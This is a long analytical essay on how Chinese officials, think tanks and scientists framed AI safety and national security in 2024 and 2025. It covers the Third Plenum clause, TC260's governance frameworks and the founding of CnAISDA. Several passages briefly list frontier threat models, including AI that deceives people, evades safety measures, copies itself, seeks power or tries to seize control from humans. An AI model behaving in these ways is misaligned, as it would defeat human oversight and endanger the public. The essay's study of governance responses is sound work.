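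The official English version, by the Party's institute for history and literature, is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The two differ mainly over *jianguan* (监管), the usual Chinese word for what a regulator does to banks or drug companies. "Oversight" could mean little more than keeping watch, whereas Sheehan's version suggests an agency with rules to enforce. The official translators also added "to ensure", which makes safety the purpose of the system, but in the Chinese wording, the system only concerns AI *anquan*.

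The translators' choice of "safety" attracted attention because, as Concordia AI points out, official translations of some earlier documents had used "security". But the Chinese word had not changed, and the translators were writing for foreign readers less than a year after China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Their choice is therefore weak evidence of a change in what the leadership meant.

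The clause's position in the resolution is better evidence. It appears in the chapter on national security, in a subsection on the governance of public security, which here means protecting the population from large-scale dangers. The same subsection calls for better disaster prevention and relief, stricter food and drug safety, and early warning of biological risks. Sheehan concludes that the Party had in mind dangers on the scale of natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. The resolution briefly covers AI-generated content in another section, so Sheehan is confident that this clause is about something else. Interviewed by Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan called the clause the first direct reference to AI safety, in the sense of public safety, in such a high-level policy document.

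That reasoning is persuasive about content control, but it does not show that the leadership was worried about runaway AI. The clause comes right after a call to strengthen the cybersecurity system, so a cybersecurity official could reasonably take it to be about protecting AI systems from hackers, or about accidents with self-driving cars and automated power grids.

Official explanations over the following weeks did not settle the matter. One explainer published with the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention frontier risk. An opinion article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, came much closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and for keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. A Party study guide said that development must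 not come at the expense of safety and called for more forward-looking prevention.

Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, gave the most practical interpretation, and his agency was likely to do much of the regulating. In an interview with the state news agency Xinhua on 12 August, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the misuse he wanted to prevent consisted of leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. He also called for stronger domestic models and more computing power. Zhuang thus applied the plenum's language about safety mainly to problems that the CAC already handled.

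The clause gave no deadline and named no responsible agency. It was also unclear whether a new law would follow. In May the State Council had listed an AI law as "under preparation", but in July an official of the national legislature indicated that AI legislation would be gradual and rely on existing rules where possible.

It is uncertain whether the scientists helped bring about the clause. Sheehan considers Yao one of the computer scientists the government listens to most, and notes that Xi sent Yao a personal letter to mark 20 years of work in China. But Sheehan describes the evidence that such warnings reached China's top leaders as circumstantial. On 17 July, during the plenum, Xinhua published an article about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It discussed the risk that they could deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. The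 article drew on the paper about extreme risks that Yao and Xue Lan had co-written, so the scientists' ideas had reached an important state news agency. But it probably came too late to affect the resolution, which must have been almost finished by then.

The Party classed AI safety as a national security matter in July 2024, before scholars began to make that case most openly at the end of the year. The scientists may have influenced the clause, but their public warnings up to then had mostly been about risks to humanity, and officials supplied the security classification themselves.

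At the Internet Security Conference on 31 July, Wu Shizhong, a former head of the agency that protects state secrets, also called for more work on interpretability and safety testing. Wu had looked at published AI papers and found far fewer on safety than on new capabilities. Shanghai's city government set up an AI safety and governance laboratory on 8 July, and Beijing's opened a similar institute on 3 September under Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction the year before.

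### Two scholars take "the perspective of national security"

That summer, Yang Xiaoguang, a researcher in mathematics and systems science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Chen Kaihua, a professor of public policy at the academy's university, published "Risks and Governance of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of National Security" in the journal *National Governance*. *To Serve Man* (Yang and Chen, 2024), a blog essay that reprints the piece with an English translation, presents the article as a good example of a Chinese approach that starts from state security, while European and American writers more often start from ethics and individual rights.

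Yang and Chen quote Xi's instruction to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and then describe five groups of risks.

They begin with national competitiveness. They argue that China was still following the United States, citing ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, which had both appeared there first. They attribute part of the gap to American restrictions and the rest to talent, data and chips. Chinese researchers made up 26 per cent of the world's leading AI researchers in 2022, up from 10 per cent in 2019, but the United States still attracted the most talent. One American open dataset grew by about 386 terabytes a month, more than most Chinese open datasets contained in total. Chinese chips were also slower, and the software for programming them was immature.

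Their technical risks include opaque and biased models, leaks of state secrets and intellectual property violations. The cybersecurity risks include AI-assisted hacking, fraud with faked images and voices, and faults that spread through connected devices into the physical world. The economic and social risks are unemployment, weaker thinking skills and a wider gap between people who can use AI and people who cannot.

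The last group is ideological. Yang and Chen cite a study that found OpenAI's GPT-4 to be the most left-wing and liberal of the models tested, and Meta's LLaMA the most right-wing. They worry that foreign models could gradually change the values of young Chinese people and make it easier for Western countries to interfere in China. They also warn that countries with the best AI could turn others into "digital colonies".

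The list does not include loss of control. Yang and Chen use the word "uncontrollable" for a model's value orientation, by which they mean its political leanings. They come closest to the scientists' concern in a passage on cyberspace, where they suggest that faults in AI could grow into major disasters through the internet of things. Their example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 after its software mistook the person for something like a floating plastic bag. That was an error by a weak system, whereas Gao's 2021 paper had warned about a system too capable for people to correct. Yang and Chen also do not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

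Some of their remedies would still be useful against frontier risk. They propose a national expert committee, a dedicated AI regulator, a system for risk assessment and early warning, and research on defences for every stage of a model's life, from algorithms and data to use. Other proposals respond to the particular threats they list: domestically controlled chips and software, unemployment insurance, tools for tracing AI-generated content, and an international technology alliance to guard against political hegemony in algorithms.

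Neither author was known for warning about frontier risk, and one article cannot represent all Chinese security scholarship. But the article, like the security ministry's 2023 post, shows that someone could write at length about AI and national security without mentioning loss of control. Advocates who wanted to use this language would have to add loss of control to an already long list of dangers.

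### How Framework 1.0 sorts the risks

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou. The CAC arranged the release, according to Geopolitechs, and TC260 gathered contributions from across the AI community. MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reports that Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, called the document one of the government's "landmark achievements". Geopolitechs describes it as a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for more detailed rules.

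The framework's English name varied between "safety" and "security". TC260 titled its own translation *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (TC260, 2024), but the state news agency headlined its English report *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (Xinhua, 2024).

TC260 says the framework is meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The framework's principles include aims that can conflict. They give priority to innovation, but also make preventing AI safety risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". They commit China to protecting its sovereignty and security, and to ensuring that AI benefits humanity.

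The committee then lists 26 risks in two equal classes. The first covers faults in the technology itself, in its models and algorithms, its data, and the systems that run it. These include unexplainable decisions, invented facts, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. TC260 also complains about foreign policy here, warning that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain, which could interrupt supplies of chips, software and tools.

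The second class covers risks from how people use AI, which TC260 divides into risks to cyberspace, the real world, cognition and ethics. Cognitive risks include "cognitive warfare", which means using AI to spread fake news and influence what a population believes. The framework does not rank its 26 risks by severity. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets requirements for each.

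### Weapons and loss of control in the text

The passage on weapons, titled "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", comes under real-world risks. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military purposes. TC260 warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It adds that people could use AI to create cyber weapons that find weaknesses automatically and attack many targets. The committee calls these serious risks to national security, economic security and public health.

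Loss of control is the last of the framework's 26 risks, and TC260 lists it under ethics. The two risks before it in that category are discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order, including changes in people's views on employment, having children and education. TC260 warns that future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans", which is clearly the danger the scientists warn about. Elsewhere the framework uses "loss of control" in its everyday sense, for a self-driving car or medical system that fails after misuse or an attack.

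TC260 does not describe loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. It uses that phrase for weapons and for harmful online content, so the omission is probably deliberate. The committee seems to have kept loss of control in the category where the science ministry's experts had placed human control in 2021. The plenum had put AI safety as a whole under national security seven weeks earlier, but that had not yet changed how the cybersecurity committee classified loss of control.

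Most of the Beijing red lines have some counterpart in the framework.

| Red line of March 2024 | Closest passage in Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|
| AI copies or improves itself without approval | AI copies itself; nothing on AI improving itself |
| AI seeks power | AI acquires resources, seeks power and tries to take control from people |
| AI helps design weapons of mass destruction | AI helps non-experts design, make, obtain and use such weapons |
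| AI carries out cyberattacks on its own | People use AI to automate attacks and design cyber weapons |
| AI deceives designers or regulators | No counterpart |

The overlap suggests that the drafters knew the scientific debate, but it does not show that they took their list from the Beijing statement. In February, a month before the meeting, TC260 had already referred to "long-term risks", including deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberspace, in a technical document on generative AI. The September framework left out deception. Both the committee and the scientists may have drawn on ideas already common in the international literature.

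### What TC260 proposed to do about them

TC260's countermeasures are more specific for weapons than for loss of control. It recommends that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training data. Under its recommendations, developers should also remove features that people might abuse, and get better at tracing the end use of their systems so that nobody uses them to make weapons of mass destruction. Companies that supply models abroad should comply with export controls.

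These measures address the right problem, but only partly. A developer can delete weapons manuals from the training data, but a capable model may still infer some dangerous steps from ordinary chemistry or biology. Tracing end use is also difficult once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do.

TC260 places loss of control under ethical risks, for which it offers only two technical measures. One is to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The other is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors with efficient emergency controls. Such a control might stop a system that was misbehaving at a power company, but it would do less about one that had already copied itself to other computers. TC260 does not propose any test for whether a model can copy itself in this way.

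Concordia AI judged that the technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at frontier risks. That is fair for loss of control, but a little harsh for weapons. Several of the framework's general recommendations would also help to keep AI under control, even though TC260 does not link them to that danger:

- research on explaining how AI systems reach decisions, and on correcting their errors;
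- "reliable alignment algorithms", which developers should use to keep risks to values and ethics under control;
- tests in isolated environments, and the ability to return a product to an earlier version;
- shared reports of incidents, with emergency plans and drills;
- human authorisation and control wherever government and other sensitive sectors use AI, and the ability to return quickly to human methods after an accident.

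In what is potentially its most forceful recommendation, TC260 wants authorities to register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, as well as those in particular industries, and to require safety protections throughout their life cycle. The Beijing signatories had asked for something very similar in March. But TC260 gives no number for the threshold, and setting one could also reduce regulation. DLA Piper understands the proposal to mean that only systems above the threshold or in the chosen sectors would need official approval, whereas existing rules covered all systems. The text does not include the word "only", so it could mean either a new duty for the most powerful models or an exemption for the rest.

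For the time being, the warning about self-copying AI imposed no duty on companies. They faced much stricter checks on other matters through the CAC's filing system, which also gave regulators access to models before release. Developers registered 238 public chatbots and image generators this way in 2024. The tests came from TC260's February document and concentrated on political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so a company could lose its place in the market over a political answer.

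TC260 expected to revise the framework as the technology changed, and the second version a year later gave loss of control a more prominent place.

### Four commentaries in a security journal

After the framework's release, the journal *China Information Security* published four expert commentaries on it. The government's China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center supervises the journal, so its readers probably included many people who would have to implement the framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises all four commentaries.

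Researchers at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state-backed body, treated the framework mainly as a programme for writing standards, such as safety requirements for generative AI services. Professors at Zhejiang University wanted more attention to newer problems, including AI agents and AI in robots. A researcher at the evaluation centre highlighted the provisions on preventing loss of human control, aligning AI with human values and responding to emergencies. TC260 had put loss of control at the end of its list of risks, so the centre gave this danger more prominence than the framework did.

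The commentary from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, drew most directly on the scientists' warnings. The laboratory's experts called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that people cannot yet identify well enough to estimate. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who had signed the Beijing red lines, and cited the third IDAIS meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September. They also described AI as a dual-use technology that could make cyber and biological technology more dangerous when combined with them.

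The Venice participants had gone further than the Beijing group in describing the institutions they wanted. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), whose title echoes the Shanghai report, asked countries to set up domestic authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks. Those authorities would coordinate their emergency plans, and developers would have to show them that their models stayed within the red lines. States, companies and donors would fund independent research on how to verify safety claims. The statement is dated 8 September, the day before TC260 released its framework, so it could hardly have influenced the framework's text.

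It influenced how experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory explained the text afterwards. They combined Hinton's warning with a description of AI as a dual-use technology, a term that security officials already used for missiles and pathogens. Concordia AI takes the citations as a sign that international exchanges shape Chinese views of AI risk even among people who do not attend them. Concordia AI promotes such exchanges and has an interest in that conclusion, but the citations support it.

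## December 2024 to mid-2025: scholars make the national security case outright

In 2024 Li Yan, who researches technology and cybersecurity at CICIR, the think tank with close ties to the security authorities, complained that Chinese scholars still lacked a practical framework for treating AI as a national security problem. Li Yan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, divided the subject into two questions: why AI matters to national security, and how the state can protect national security in this field. Li Yan calls work on the second question *anquanhua*, the Chinese translation of "securitization". Political scientists use that term for the way people come to see something as a threat, but Li Yan uses it to mean building up the state's ability to deal with the threat, and so *anquanhua* is something to encourage.

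Between December 2024 and March 2025, policy scholars published three more specific arguments. All three concerned catastrophic misuse of AI, but only one included a call for the state to put human extinction on the national security agenda.

### A security think tank on AI

The Party's Central Publicity Department approved the founding of CICIR's research centre on Xi's holistic national security concept. In December 2024 the head of the centre's office published an essay on AI safety in the journal *Contemporary China and World*. Concordia AI summarised the essay and took it as evidence that AI governance had become part of national security thinking.

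The essay starts from the premise that AI is the newest, most dynamic and most prominent domain of national security. Its list of dangers includes attacks that trick AI models, decisions that nobody can explain, deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking and social disruption, as well as China developing AI more slowly than other countries. The CICIR scholars accept that a scientific innovation could set off a catastrophe.

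The scholars base their appeal to doctrine on the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, which called for a system of AI safety oversight. They therefore expect AI safety to be a "key area of work for the next five years", and they tell officials that the Party's own classification requires this work of them.

The scholars call "development first, governance later" untenable and want the state to govern AI early, while it develops the technology. This follows from their premise about catastrophe, since a regulator can fine a company for a misleading chatbot and make it fix the problem, but nobody can take back a released pathogen. The argument is weaker for deepfakes, which a government can manage by trial and error. The premise that slow development is itself a danger could also support the opposite policy, since a ministry could cite it against any test that delayed a Chinese model.

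Their specific requests are easier to connect to the dangers they list. They want the state to prevent misuse of AI in high-risk fields such as CBRN weapons, an obvious duty for any security authority. They also ask for interpretability research, which would help with unexplained decisions, and legal action against AI-driven cyberattacks, which would probably achieve less because many attackers are abroad or work for governments. Finally, they propose an international AI institution under the United Nations and oversight by several kinds of organisation.

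Concordia AI points out that the essay repeats the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" but does not explicitly discuss loss of control. The scholars may have thought the danger too speculative. It is also an awkward subject for people whose work is to identify hostile actors, because the AI system that escaped control could come from one of China's own leading companies. Even so, officials who followed their advice on interpretability research and early governance might reduce the risk.

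### Lu Chuanying puts existential risk on the agenda

Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, went further in an essay published on 5 February 2025 in *People's Tribune*, a journal that *People's Daily* manages. Lu had taken part in unofficial talks with American think tanks on cybersecurity and AI. *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building International Rules for the Development of AI") (Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, 2023) listed him as a special expert at the Tsinghua security research centre that Fu Ying leads. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, had signed the Beijing red lines.

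According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, Lu traced the risks that AI poses to national security to three sources:

- safety defects in the technology itself;
- misuse and irresponsible deployment;
- society's lack of adequate ways to respond.

According to the newsletter, these categories resemble those of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Lu thus presented an international classification of AI risks to Party readers as an analysis of national security.

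Lu's most concrete examples are automated cyberattacks and the use of "black-box" AI, whose reasoning people cannot inspect, in critical decisions such as nuclear command and control. Such a system might mistake a missile test for an attack, and commanders would have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. This could happen without an AI seeking power or escaping from a laboratory. It is also the easiest part of Lu's case for a sceptical general to accept, since accidental nuclear war is clearly a security matter.

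Lu appeals to Xi's doctrine in demanding that national security agendas include existential risk and irreversible harm to society from AI. The doctrine makes the people's safety the purpose of national security, so if AI could kill everyone in China, it belongs on those agendas. But that does not mean security agencies should manage the problem. They are good at keeping secrets and finding enemies, whereas researchers who want to stop an AI system from deceiving its developers need to compare results and admit failures.

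Lu's proposed policy partly avoids this difficulty. He wants an institution to coordinate safety work among the government, companies and research bodies, and mentions as a possible example the US AI Safety Institute, which belonged to the Commerce Department and tested companies' models. Lu therefore uses security language to explain why the state should act, but proposes a technical, civilian body to do the work. His premises support better coordination, because the developers who understand the systems are not the officials responsible for emergencies, but they do not establish what powers the new body should have, which is the harder question if a company refuses to cooperate.

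In February Lu wanted existential risk on the national security agenda, but in a talk to the technology company Alibaba on 3 April he described it as more critical than AI's risks to "national and military security". The two statements are compatible if he meant that the agenda was too narrow. They also suit their audiences, since Party readers needed a reason to take up the subject and Alibaba's staff needed one to talk to Americans about it.

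Lu told Alibaba that China and the United States still had three common interests in AI safety. Scientists in both countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, worried about existential risk. Both governments had reason to keep advanced AI away from irresponsible actors, and both could gain from compatible technical standards. He wanted companies to join diplomats in talks. Later in the year, Lu took much the same position in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* ("The New Stage of China-US AI Competition under Trump 2.0") (Lu and Cai, 2025), again seeing room for cooperation on safety, standards and the spread of AI weapons.

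Talk of non-proliferation invites a comparison with nuclear weapons, which some Chinese scholars consider misleading. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) identify two mistakes in it. People emphasise that both technologies are disruptive but neglect how differently they work, and they treat relations between China and the United States as a second Cold War, which leaves out every other country and organisation that matters. The first objection is serious for anyone who wants to control AI through lists and inspections, because anyone can copy a published model in an afternoon, whereas uranium is a material that inspectors can weigh. Su and Jia do not dismiss the danger, and they too want countries to cooperate on AI safety, but under rules that suit AI.

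Other scholars applied the security framework to problems that had little to do with extinction. Lu's former colleague Feng Shuai, a co-author of the 2023 Shanghai report, wrote about the regime's own security. In *人工智能与政治安全形态演变* ("AI and the Changing Form of Political Security"), Feng and Xue Shikun (2025) argue that AI is becoming part of the political security system and changing the security of state power, institutions and values. Weng, whose comparison with Chernobyl suggests a sudden disaster, also wanted the state to stop AI from passing on energy consumption, "ethical debt" and social breakdown to later generations.

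### AI and biological weapons

The third argument came from the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, a think tank that the science ministry supervises directly. On 31 March its researchers published an article on biological safety after the Covid-19 pandemic that listed AI among the growing dangers. One of the researchers, Xu Ye, had experience of turning research into policy, having helped to draft several Five-Year Plans and the government's 2017 plan for AI.

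AI Safety in China lists the ways the researchers thought AI could make biological risks worse. Software that predicts and designs proteins could help someone make new toxins or biological weapons. Models of disease could show an attacker how to spread a pathogen more effectively, and generative AI could collect and analyse the information needed for an attack. The researchers also imagined "smart microorganisms" that attack chosen targets, and warned that hackers could attack the digital tools used to design and manufacture drugs.

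Attacks on manufacturing software are an ordinary cybersecurity problem, while targeted microorganisms are much more speculative. But China already had a biosecurity law and counted biosecurity as a domain of national security, so the researchers needed little new doctrine for any of these dangers and only had to show that AI made a recognised threat worse.

They asked the state to list dual-use technologies, register the institutions and people working with them, and give those people specialised training. They also wanted stronger safeguards against terrorists, and wanted China to take the lead in writing international standards, for example to stop people from using AI to misuse the synthesis of genetic material.

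The requests follow closely from the premise, but registration covers only people who work in known laboratories. It would miss someone who downloaded an open model and used it in private. Controls on synthesis could still stop that person, who would have to obtain physical material at some point. The researchers' remedies therefore work best on the biological side of the problem and leave open what AI developers should do.

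A ministry could act on this argument more easily than on the other two, but Chinese regulators had shown little interest in the combination of AI and biology. Concordia AI's newsletter found only one exception among regulations and standards, the cybersecurity committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024.

### What leaders and official plans said

Senior officials also spoke more often about AI risk in these months, starting before Lu's essay appeared. On 21 January Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and head of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, addressed the World Economic Forum in Davos. The day before, Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

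Ding called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a common Chinese expression for a very likely but neglected danger. He said China would "not engage in reckless international competition". He compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence on a motorway without them. He wanted the UN to have a central role in AI governance, as it had in nuclear and biological governance, and said that AI should not become a "game for the rich".

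Concordia AI knew of no earlier use of "gray rhino" for international AI competition. Top officials rarely apply the term to specific risks, and when they used it about finance, government action tended to accompany it. Ding's choice of the term was therefore significant. But he was warning about a race between countries, which is a different danger from an AI system escaping control, though it could encourage developers to neglect safety. His speech was also consistent with China's regular criticism of American export controls.

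The National Emergency Response Plan of 25 February, which replaced a plan from 2005, was less dramatic but had more administrative weight. It sets out how China should prevent, respond to and recover from major disasters, and lists AI safety among the risks that need monitoring, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and unusual financial activity. This gave emergency officials a reason to watch for AI dangers, but the plan did not specify whether they should look for a self-copying model, a failed power grid or a wave of automated fraud. Lu's essay had appeared only 20 days earlier, so it almost certainly had no effect on the plan.

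Three days later the Politburo held a study session on "constructing a safer China". Xi treated AI safety as part of national security, and the session placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. The Third Plenum had used much the same grouping the previous July. The session added a call for "preemptive prevention" in these fields, which suits risks that a government cannot safely learn about by waiting for an accident. But the government's annual work report in March, which mentioned large models for the first time, did not mention AI safety.

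Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote about AI again in *Qiushi* on 15 April, exactly 11 years after Xi set out the holistic national security concept. His 2024 article in the journal had listed AI among other non-traditional risks. In the new essay, AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change. He called its development "explosive" and said it could reshape civilisation, the balance of power between countries and the way states govern society. He also accused advanced countries of maliciously preventing others from catching up, and called for better risk assessment and prevention to keep technology "safe, reliable and controllable".

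*AI Safety in China* suggests that this phrase shows concern about loss of control. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because Chen's complaint about foreign obstruction fits equally well with the phrase's older meaning of Chinese control over technology.

Ten days after Chen's essay, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges", a phrase the government had not used about AI before. He asked for faster work on laws, policies and ethical guidelines, and for systems of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. This was more specific than the plenum's single clause about oversight, though Xi did not say which risks the systems should detect.

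The session was at least as much about catching up. Xi told officials to "face up to gaps" and "redouble efforts", as quoted in Li Shenglong's *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics* (unofficial translation). He wanted better basic research, self-reliance in advanced chips and software, tax incentives and government purchases of AI. The official account did not mention artificial general intelligence, or even generative AI. The guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an expert in computer vision and pattern recognition who rarely discussed large models in public.

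The emergency plan is the closer source for Xi's words about monitoring and warning. Two months earlier, it had assigned AI to the state's ordinary system for detecting and handling disasters, and officials could apply that system's vocabulary to AI without having read any warning about extinction. Some outside analysts see the influence of frontier-risk advocates in Xi's words. Both explanations could be true, since scientists may have helped put AI on the list of risks in the first place, but the public record does not show that they did.

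Xi's wording allowed commentators to add dangers of their own. *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to Keep Firm Hold of the Initiative in AI Governance") (Zhang Xin, 2025), published in the Chinese edition of Global Times, quoted Xi's phrase about unprecedented risks and listed seven dangers that might even threaten national security. Loss of control over technology came last, after more familiar problems such as biased algorithms, privacy leaks and unemployment. The article then discussed Western countries that use technology restrictions to hold others back.

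The security ministry's own concerns had changed little since 2023. In July it warned the public that AI could become a "hidden weapon", according to Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025). The ministry worried about people using AI to fabricate disinformation, steal sensitive data and incite ideological confrontation.

### How four advocates built a national network

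In February 2025, a group of frontier-risk advocates launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied its origins in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They trace it to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Chinese experts who had joined the international discussion then wanted a Chinese equivalent that could work with these institutes.

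Four people were especially important, and each had a different kind of access. Fu Ying knew how to deal with foreign governments and had led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019. Andrew Yao had scientific prestige and Xi's public praise, and had told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xue Lan advised the State Council and had led the drafting of the Shanghai report on AI safety as a global public good. Zeng Yi had served on the UN's advisory body on AI and ran Beijing's new safety institute.

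The idea of a Chinese institute gained public support at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024. The American physicist Max Tegmark raised it on a panel, and several Chinese speakers were enthusiastic. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month. After the Third Plenum, groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that seemed to be competing for the national role, and websites appeared for a purported Chinese institute.

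In September Zeng showed the UN a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the name CnAISDA now uses in Chinese. Months passed without an official announcement, and the advocates kept watching what other countries did. Fu's centre, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (2024), published *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("Preview of the Meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes"), which told Chinese readers what to expect from the institutes' first meeting in November, including talks on risk assessment and safety tests for frontier models.

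The founders finally presented CnAISDA at a side event of the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Xue's institute for AI governance at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads. Xue introduced CnAISDA as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, and Yao spoke about the growing number of technical safety teams in China. CnAISDA's founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing academy, Shanghai AI Lab and Yao's institute. Two think tanks under the industry ministry also joined.

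Fu (2025) presented the project to an international audience in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*. She wrote that CnAISDA had government support and complained that some countries were trying to close down platforms for cooperation when people needed them. She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, about models that anyone can download. Fu accepted that such models may be easier to misuse but thought their openness made faults easier to find. Many of China's leading developers publish their models this way, so her technical argument also served a national interest.

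The founders' public case for CnAISDA did not depend on national security. None of the six proposals in their launch document mentions China's national security. The proposals cover subjects such as misuse by terrorists, shared technical tools and help for developing countries. The third is that scientists and governments should agree on risks and red lines, and it refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In this respect the founders' case was closer to the international scientific statements of 2023 and 2024 than to the CICIR essay.

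The document's English version asks for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version only asks for early warnings about such systems. An official can issue a warning without first deciding what to measure and which result is too dangerous, but setting a threshold requires both decisions. The organization's name also puts "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

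### Why CnAISDA represents China but does not test its models

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues compared CnAISDA with Britain's AI safety institute, which had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English, which fits its main job of representing China abroad.

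The government chose this design partly because several Chinese institutions had competed to be the national safety institute, and a network let it avoid choosing one of them. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes from existing organisations. The network gave the Party more freedom to change its mind, because no single body gained control of frontier safety policy.

Some of CnAISDA's members were already testing models. CAICT (the industry ministry's think tank), Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing academy examined outputs that the government considers harmful to China's image, and in some cases whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work is not always clear. A central testing body would have had to take work from these members, and would probably have needed some of the access to unreleased models that the internet regulator already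 had. Neither would have been easy for a group of professors without a clear position in the bureaucracy.

Singer and colleagues find the CnAISDA founders' claim of government support credible but could not establish which department gave it. They suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, as one possibility. That would be consistent with CnAISDA's inclusion of the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry think tank with little record in international AI policy. The center's role may have been to provide administrative support, or to speak for economic development among people more concerned about safety.

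The timing also discouraged giving CnAISDA a stronger domestic role. The success of the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January, had made the leadership more eager to use AI for economic growth. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The founders seem to have been sincerely worried about catastrophe, and the association gave them a recognised platform for saying so. But it also let China talk to foreign safety institutes without imposing compulsory safety tests, which could have slowed Chinese developers.

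A few days before the launch, Lu had asked for a different kind of body, one that would bring the government, companies and researchers together to work on safety inside China. CnAISDA united some of the researchers, but its named founding members included no government department and none of the large commercial developers.

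## September 2025: preventing loss of control becomes a principle

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and others launched a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. The revision added a part on preventing frontier risks. In September an official document, Framework 2.0, addressed the same concern by adding a fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, to the four from 2024. Officials presented it on 15 September at Cybersecurity Week in Kunming, as Jiang (2025) reported in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*.

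### Who drafted it

CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting of Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to the CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translates. It worked with specialist AI institutions, research institutes and companies, and the result is a technical document of TC260. CNCERT/CC normally handles emergencies, which may be one reason why Framework 2.0 includes more than its predecessor on stopping a system that has gone wrong. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two other bodies, a cyberspace research academy and a CAC data centre, as the leads for Framework 3.0.

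*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the acknowledgements list the most influential technical organisations close to the government, and leading laboratories, universities and companies. The two companies it names are Alibaba and Huawei. Neither had led the public warnings about frontier risk, though Alibaba had sent people to Bletchley and its staff had heard Lu Chuanying speak on existential risk in April.

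The clearest link to the advocates is Shanghai AI Lab, whose director called in 2024 for more attention to safety. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the lab, wrote a commentary on Framework 2.0 for the CAC's website. The CAC evidently valued the lab's help in explaining the text, but this is weaker evidence of influence than helping to write the new principle would be.

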